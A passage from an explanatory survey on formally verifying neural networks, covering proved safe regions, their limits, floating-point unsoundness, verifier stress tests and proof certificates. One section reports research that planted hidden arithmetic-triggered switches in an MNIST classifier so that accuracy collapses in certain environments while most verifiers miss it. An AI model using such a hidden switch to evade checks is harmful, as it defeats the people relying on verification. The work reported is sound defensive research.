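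None of these arrangements passed verification, so the share of harmful prompts inside a proved region was zero. Some of the harmful prompts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.07 on the classifiers' scale from 0 to 1, far below the level needed to flag them. No box containing such a prompt can be safe, however tightly it fits. Running the classifier on the labelled examples would have revealed this without any proof.

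Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful prompts and calculated that the classifier would flag 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These estimates describe the fitted distributions and don't identify a region in which any particular prompt is safe.

### Checking whether an input lies in a proved region

Once a verifier has proved a region safe, a program can quickly check whether an input is in it. If the region is a box, the program compares each variable with its lower and upper limits. Checking 3,400 boxes in 30 dimensions takes at most 204,000 comparisons, which is far less work than running the language model that produces the input vector. If an activation pattern defines the region, the program runs the network once and checks which neurons are on.

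To check whether an input is in a ball, the program calculates its distance from the centre. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives an example from the ACAS Xu aircraft controller, an L1 ball of radius 0.28 around the point (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The five numbers are rescaled values of the distance, the two angles and the two speeds. The network advises "clear of conflict" everywhere inside the ball. An input of (0.20, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40) is at distance 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 0.17 from the centre, so the guarantee applies. An input whose five values each differ from the centre by 0.06 is at distance 0.30, which is outside the ball, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

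They report 125 safe regions and 52 targeted safe regions for this system, compared with 18 safe regions in the DeepSafe preprint. They don't say how many candidates they tried or how many real encounters the regions would contain. If each variable has a range of length 1 after rescaling, the ball in the example fills about 0.05% of the input space. Even 125 balls of that size with no overlap would fill less than 6%.

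Das and colleagues instead use membership checks to save time during verification. The methods they study first prove that a box of values at a hidden layer is safe. When a later query reaches that layer, the verifier checks whether the query's own box fits inside the proved one and, if so, skips the remaining layers. In a network with seven equally slow layers, a box after the second layer that contains half the queries saves 0.5 × 5/7, or about 36% of the work, not counting the time spent building and checking the box. If it contains only 5% of the queries, the saving is under 4% and the extra steps can make verification slower. The researchers found that the share of queries that fit varied widely between networks. Their tool, FastCert, therefore samples a few queries first and abandons the method if too few fit. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier version of the method.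 But all the queries in each test concerned changes to the same image, so the results don't show how often a new image would fall inside the proved box.

### Using regions to reason about a whole system

Păsăreanu and colleagues want to prove properties of complete systems, such as self-driving cars, without analysing every part at once. They use assume-guarantee reasoning, an established software verification method that describes each component by a contract. The contract states what the component guarantees and under what assumption. If the other components ensure that the assumption holds, the guarantee holds for the system.

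Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. It needs two contracts:

1. If the camera image lies in a region proved safe for "red", the classifier outputs "red".
2. If the classifier outputs "red", the brakes stop the car within three seconds.

A neural network verifier proves the first contract, and a conventional tool can prove the second without any information about images. Together, the two proofs show that the car stops whenever the camera image lies in one of the proved regions.

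That is weaker than the original requirement, which covers every red light. An image of a red light outside the regions satisfies neither assumption, so there is no guarantee that the classifier will output "red" and therefore none that the brakes will act. Păsăreanu and colleagues accept that their evidence is conditional in this way. They propose a run-time guard, a program that checks for inputs outside the proved regions and switches the system to a fail-safe action when it finds one.

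### What happens to inputs outside the regions

The network may still be right about an input outside every proved region, but there is no proof that it is, so the system needs another way to handle that input. The 2021 design for a smaller ACAS Xu system had a good fallback because it could store the original table's answer wherever a proof failed. A car's camera has no such table, and braking in response to an unrecognised image is reasonable near a junction but could cause a crash on a motorway.

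The fallback runs more often when the proved regions cover fewer of the inputs the system receives. A guard that accepted only inputs within distance 0.05 of an MNIST training image would have rejected every test image, so the fallback would have run on all of them.

Casadio and colleagues suggest placing their classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter. Sensitive questions would go to a simple rule-based system with fixed answers, and everything else would go to the chatbot. A strict guard, which would treat every question outside the boxes as sensitive, would not work here. The boxes surround only the sensitive questions, so nearly every ordinary question lies outside them and would never reach the chatbot.

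They recommend using the boxes and the classifier together, so that the classifier can still catch sensitive questions outside the boxes. But the classifier already labels every point in a proved box "sensitive", so adding the membership check would not change where any question goes. It would only tell the operator which of those decisions are covered by a proof.

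## What can still be wrong inside a region that has been proved safe?

A safety proof is a result about a mathematical model of the network. It shows that the deployed classifier is right throughout the region only if three premises hold:

1. Every point in the region has the same true label, and this is the label the verifier checked.
2. The deployed program gives the same labels as the model that the verifier analysed.
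3. The verifier made no mistake.

If any of these is false, the classifier can be wrong at a point inside a region that a verifier has reported as safe.

### When the data and the network share a mistake

The clustering method assumes that every point in a candidate region has the cluster's label. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail unnoticed. The network may assign the cluster's label throughout a region even though some inputs there should have a different one. They call such regions invalid safety regions and attribute them to training data that is not representative enough.

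Suppose a dataset contains many 1s with a short flag at the top, but no 7s in the same handwriting. The ball around these 1s may include images with a longer flag, which a person would read as 7s. No labelled 7 falls in the cluster, so nothing causes the clustering to split it. The network learned from the same data, so the length of the flag may not affect its output either. The verifier can then correctly prove that the network labels the whole ball "1", although some of the images are 7s. The agreement between the cluster and the network is weak evidence that the label is right, because the same gap in the data affected both.

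If the network does recognise the longer flag and labels those images "7", the verifier reports one of them as a counterexample, but the network is right and the region is too large. Retraining to label that image "1" would make the network worse.

Invalid safe regions are harder to catch than invalid counterexamples, because a successful proof doesn't produce an input to inspect. A counterexample is a single input, so an expert can look at it and decide what its label should be.

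### Small changes that alter the true label

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to images that alter the true label but not the network's. Most research on adversarial perturbations looks for the reverse. They tested a digit classifier certified as both correct and robust on 87% of test images. When an algorithm altered images within the certified radius, the classifier agreed with human labellers on only 63% of the altered images (the paper's introduction says 60%). When people altered the images by hand, agreement fell to 12%.

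The proofs for this classifier could all be correct. They guarantee that its answer stays the same within the radius, which is a mistake wherever the right answer changes. The 12% figure comes from images that people designed to cause disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such images are, though a safe region should contain none.

A different distance would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that turning a 3 into an 8 means changing 30 pixels by 0.4 each, while moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes 100 pixels by 0.5 each:

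| Change | True label | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the gaps in the 3 | Becomes 8 | 12 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Moving the 3 sideways | Stays 3 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |

All three distances put the 8 closer to the original than the shifted 3, so any ball around the original that includes the shifted 3 also includes the 8. A distance that always put images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels would avoid this. Finding one is about as hard as building a perfect classifier, because we could use it to label any new image by its nearest labelled example.

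Later work found that training against one kind of change can make a network worse at handling the other. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a digit classifier in several ways and measured its accuracy on three kinds of image:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Changes that keep the true label | Changes that alter the true label |
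|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial, using changes that keep the label | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, using both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Standard adversarial training, which usually enlarges the region where a network keeps its label, made this network worse at changing its label when it should. Using both kinds of change at once gave a compromise. The tests used only about 100 altered images of each kind.

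Rauter and colleagues also found that they could not generate reliable labels automatically. Retraining the ordinary network on 500 altered images with labels from the generating algorithm reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%. With labels chosen by ten people instead, accuracy was 95.0%.

Photographs have the same problem at much smaller radii. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a robust CIFAR-10 classifier by changing each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The classifier mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to label the mislabelled images. From their answers, the researchers judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. For 39% of these, most of the human raters chose the same wrong label as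 the network.

Those 727 images are invalid counterexamples, because the benchmark counts them as errors even though the original label no longer fits. If the network had kept the original label throughout the balls around them, a verifier could have proved those balls safe, and they would have been invalid safe regions. The researchers estimate that people would label only about 90% of all the attacked images correctly, assuming people made no mistakes on the images the network got right. The estimate is rough because there were so few raters, but it suggests that nobody should expect a network to keep the original label everywhere at this radius.

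Researchers know less about large changes to an input that leave the network's label the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations also helps with these.

### What can replace the same-label assumption?

Gopinath and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that clustering is reliable close to known inputs, though they accept that it can't replace a neural network as a general classifier. A network learns to focus on some features and ignore others, which they argue can make it inaccurate even near known inputs. They think clustering can serve as an oracle there, a trusted source of correct labels, but they add that noise from irrelevant variables can weaken this argument.

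The argument is plausible for points very close to an example, but a cluster's ball can extend much further. Its radius depends on how spread out the examples are, not on how far an input can move before its true label changes. The argument is stronger for the aircraft clusters, which have many inputs and few variables, than for the digit clusters.

For the aircraft networks, we can check much of the assumption against the original lookup table and the equations of motion. Images have neither, so people have to judge them. If a reviewer checks 300 random points from a region and finds no wrong labels, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the region's volume has a different true label. But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, images that look like another digit may take up far less than 1% of the volume. In a more demanding review, people would try to edit images within the region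 until they looked like another digit, much as people did for Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made test. A single success would show that the region is invalid.

### The deployed program may compute different scores

Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The result of each operation is therefore rounded. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

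A neuron may add hundreds of terms, and because of rounding, the result can depend on the order in which they are added. That order depends on the hardware, the software library and even how many inputs the program processes at once. On parallel hardware it can also vary from run to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can therefore be right about a network computed with exact real numbers but wrong about the deployed version.

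One of their examples is a neuron that adds 512 copies of 1/256, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again. Computed from left to right, every step is exact and the result is 2, so a verifier that tracks rounding in this order concludes that the output can only be 2. But if the computer starts with 2⁵³, each 1/256 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

The researchers used neurons like this as hidden switches in an MNIST classifier. The classifier normally got 98.11% of test images right, but when a switch detected a particular kind of arithmetic, accuracy fell to 0.11%. They built one pair of networks to react to 32-bit or 64-bit precision and three more to react to the order of addition. They then ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, and tested whether ten verifier set-ups could detect each type of switch:

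| Switch | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 0 of 10 |
| Order 1 (easiest to detect) | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order 2 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order 3 (hardest to detect) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With the easiest switch, one program running on a graphics processor classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. The hardest switch never activated in these environments, so the verifiers' failure to detect it shows a gap in their guarantees rather than an observed fault.

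The researchers sabotaged these networks, so the results don't show how often ordinary networks fail this way. Rounding normally changes scores very little and matters mainly when the margin is close to zero. This is a particular concern for methods that expand a region as far as possible, because the lowest margin in such a region may be barely positive.

Running the verifier with exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still be checking the real-number network. Szász and colleagues suggest two remedies:

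- Run the network in an environment that always adds numbers in the same order, and have the verifier follow that order and the same precision and rounding rules.
- Use fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, so that rounding errors have a known limit.

They don't provide a verifier that implements either remedy. They also suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard, which would make it difficult to cover every order exactly.

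The deployed program can also differ from the verified model because developers usually export a trained network to another file format before verifying it. According to *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), the exported version may record only the operations from one run, or treat image borders or input scaling differently. A proof about the exported version may then not apply to the deployed program.

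### Testing verifiers on problems with known answers

Verifiers are hard to check on ordinary problems because nobody knows the right answers in advance. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in the annual competition use a majority vote when verifiers disagree because of small numerical differences. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the judges treat the region as safe. An error shared by several verifiers could therefore go unnoticed.

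SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples that a verifier should not miss. Troxell and colleagues instead build networks and regions that are safe by design, using nine types of construction. These include:

- **Constant output.** The first layers give the same output everywhere in the region, so the rest of the network can be as large as the designer likes. For example, ReLU(0.2 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.4) is zero whenever x is between 0.2 and 0.4.
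- **Linked neurons.** Two neurons have weighted sums x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1, where x is between −1 and 1. The sums always add up to 0.2, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. If the expected label's score is the larger of the two outputs and the other label scores 0, the margin is always at least 0.1. But either neuron can output zero, so a verifier that considers them separately can't prove this without splitting.
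- **Shrinking differences.** Each layer reduces the largest possible change in its input. If ten layers each reduce it by 10%, a change of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.007, which is too small to overcome a large enough starting margin.
- **Exact radius.** An optimiser calculates the largest safe radius, and the test uses a slightly smaller one.

The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 such problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. One verifier, nnenum, encloses all the outputs a network can produce.

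| Verifier | Correct proofs | False counterexamples | No answer | Unsupported or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerances, the small errors a program allows when comparing numbers. Some occurred when the test radius was 99.9% of the exact limit. The answers treated as correct in those tests also came from a numerical optimiser, so they are less certain than answers derived by algebra.

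Another 22 problems used networks whose scores are polynomials. The researchers checked each region for safety by searching from 50 random starting points for a point where the margin reached zero. This search can miss such a point, so it doesn't prove that a region is safe, and these 22 answers are weaker than the paper's title suggests.

All 225 regions are supposed to be safe, so these tests can't reveal a false proof of safety, which is the more dangerous error. The researchers found one when they tested regions slightly larger than the exact limit. In some settings, an unnamed verifier checked several wrong labels in turn but returned only the last result. If "8" could outscore the correct label, "3", but the last label checked, "1", could not, the verifier reported that the region was safe. The developers have since fixed the bug. DeepSafe would probably have avoided it, because it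 runs a separate query for each wrong label and each query returns only one result.

### Checking the proof with a smaller program

To check a proof, other people need a certificate, which is a record of how the verifier reached the proof. A separate program, the checker, confirms each step without repeating the search that found the proof. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so there is less code to trust.

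The two-neuron network from earlier sections shows how this works. Its margin is 1 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), where p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3. A certificate could contain these claims:

- p and q both lie between −0.6 and 0.6.
- ReLU(p) ≤ p/2 + 0.3 and ReLU(q) ≤ q/2 + 0.3.
- The margin is therefore at least 1 − x₁ − 0.6, which is at least 0.1.

The checker calculates the ranges of p and q. It then tests each line at −0.6 and 0.6, which is enough because the ReLU never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Finally, it adds the inequalities. If the verifier split the region into cases, the checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

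George and colleagues built TorchLean for this. It uses Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. TorchLean runs and verifies a network from the same definition, so the network doesn't have to be exported for verification. It can calculate bounds itself or check certificates from outside tools. It also includes a detailed model of 32-bit arithmetic, with proofs about how the basic operations round.

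On 30 verification tasks for MNIST classifiers, TorchLean proved 6 regions safe with its own bounds. α-CROWN, running outside Lean, reported 13 as safe, but those results count as checked only after TorchLean replays their certificates. On a linear classifier, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 small digit images at a radius of 0.02, averaging 0.032 milliseconds per check. A linear classifier has no unstable neurons, so it is much easier to verify than an ordinary network.

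TorchLean's detailed model of 32-bit arithmetic is very slow. One step in designing a neural controller took 1,212 seconds with this model, compared with about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. For the MNIST tasks, TorchLean used ordinary floating-point numbers. Lean's kernel can't prove anything about these numbers, so the six MNIST results still depend on the computer's arithmetic behaving as expected.

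TorchLean also leaves GPU code and exporters for other formats outside its proofs. Developers have to test that these match the Lean definition or state that they assume it. A checked certificate mainly protects against errors in the verifier, and TorchLean's shared definition removes some of the differences between the verified and deployed networks. Neither can show that the images in a region have the right label.

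### What to report about a safe region

A claim that a region is safe should include enough detail for readers to judge each premise. It should also mention queries that timed out, because omitting them makes a network look easier to verify than it is. The table lists the main details and compares them with what the DeepSafe preprint reports for its aircraft regions.

| Item | What to state | DeepSafe's aircraft regions |
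|---|---|---|
| Shape | The centre and radius, or the limits of every variable | Balls, with no centres or radii listed |
| Distance | The distance used in the proof and the scale of each variable | L1 for the proof, although the clustering used L2 |
| Label source | Where the labels came from, and why they should hold between examples | Labelled inputs; experts confirmed the 18 safe regions |
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings, the wrong labels it ruled out, and any certificate | Reluplex, which ruled out all four wrong labels; no certificate mentioned |
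| Arithmetic | The precision and order of operations in the proof and in use, and the lowest margin proved | Not stated |
| Timeouts | The time limit and the number of unanswered queries | 12 hours per region; 12 regions had at least one query without an answer |
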